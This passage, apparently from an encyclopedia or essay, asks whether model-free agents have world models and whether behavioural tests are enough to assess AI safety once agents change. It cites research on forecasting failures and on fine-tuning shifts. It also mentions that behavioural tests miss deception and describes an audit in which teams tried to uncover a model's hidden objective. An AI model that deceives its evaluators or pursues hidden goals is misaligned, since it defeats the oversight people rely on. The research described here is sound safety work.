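Whether model-free training produces systems without a model depends on what counts as having one. If a recoverable model is enough, any model-free agent that is competent at deep enough goals has one. Some model-free learners also encode the dynamics, and the model-free Sokoban agent uses plans that depend on the rules for moving boxes. These cases show that model-free training can yield a model, but not that it always yields one the agent uses.

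The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* discusses an argument that model-free systems lack a clean division into a world model, a set of values and a planner. A policy that such a system learns for one reward may do very badly under another. If so, nobody could redirect the system by changing its goal and leaving its knowledge in place. The argument is strongest for agents trained on one reward. An agent that had learned to pursue many goals would already accept a new one, whether or not it stored its knowledge separately.

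The claim is also disputed for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that models which generate text one piece at a time lack world models in principle, and reviews evidence for and against it.

### When behaviour is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter what is inside an agent. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will recover under its present procedures can count them. Seth and Sankarapu, who argue that regulators rely too much on behavioural tests, agree that such tests are enough for limits on bias and for showing that a system has some capability. An agent that has broken into a computer has shown that it can, whether it planned the attack or looked up each step.

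Someone assessing a dangerous capability could also rely on limits on competence. No agent will reliably achieve long sequences of goals in an environment whose dynamics nobody can learn, and applying this limit doesn't require a theory of how the agent works. Two behaviourally equivalent agents would cause the same harm in the same environment, so differences in their internal structure seem irrelevant to safety as long as neither agent changes.

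In practice, people and circumstances do change agents, and agents that behaved identically can then behave differently. The planner and the table diverge when the hinge rusts and an engineer corrects one entry in each, and the two medical AIs diverge when the second drug arrives. *Behavior versus structure*, a page on the theory of agents, illustrates the difference with sorting programs. Quicksort and bubble sort put any list in the same order, but on a million items in random order, quicksort makes about 28 million comparisons on average and bubble sort can make 500 billion. If the operator introduces a limit of a billion comparisons, only quicksort will reliably finish.

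Real networks differ in this way as well. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares small networks that draw the same pictures. Some evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images to breed from, and others learned the pictures by standard training. Gradually varying the networks' weights revealed clear differences in how the two kinds organise the picture internally. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) concludes more generally that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still differ under intervention.

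Predictions based on behaviour also tend to fail when conditions change. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) forecast a small language model's rare failures from samples of its behaviour. The average forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the model was used on different families of prompts than those sampled. Training the model to be more predictable reduced the error by a similar factor in both conditions, so behavioural methods can improve without explaining the mechanism.

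A safety test may also no longer apply after the agent receives further training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied versions of two open language models that had been trained further on tasks that weren't necessarily harmful. In many categories these versions behaved worse on average, and the differences among versions of the same model were often larger than the average change. Versions of the same model started out identical in behavior and structure, so the result is not evidence about hidden differences in structure.

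Evidence about an agent's internals would help with these cases, but researchers can't always provide it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey methods for studying the mechanisms inside neural networks. They write that behavioural tests are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deception, and that it isn't clear whether current internal methods can handle them. Seth and Sankarapu consider those methods too immature to close the gap alone, but they cite an encouraging experiment in which several teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. The teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data.
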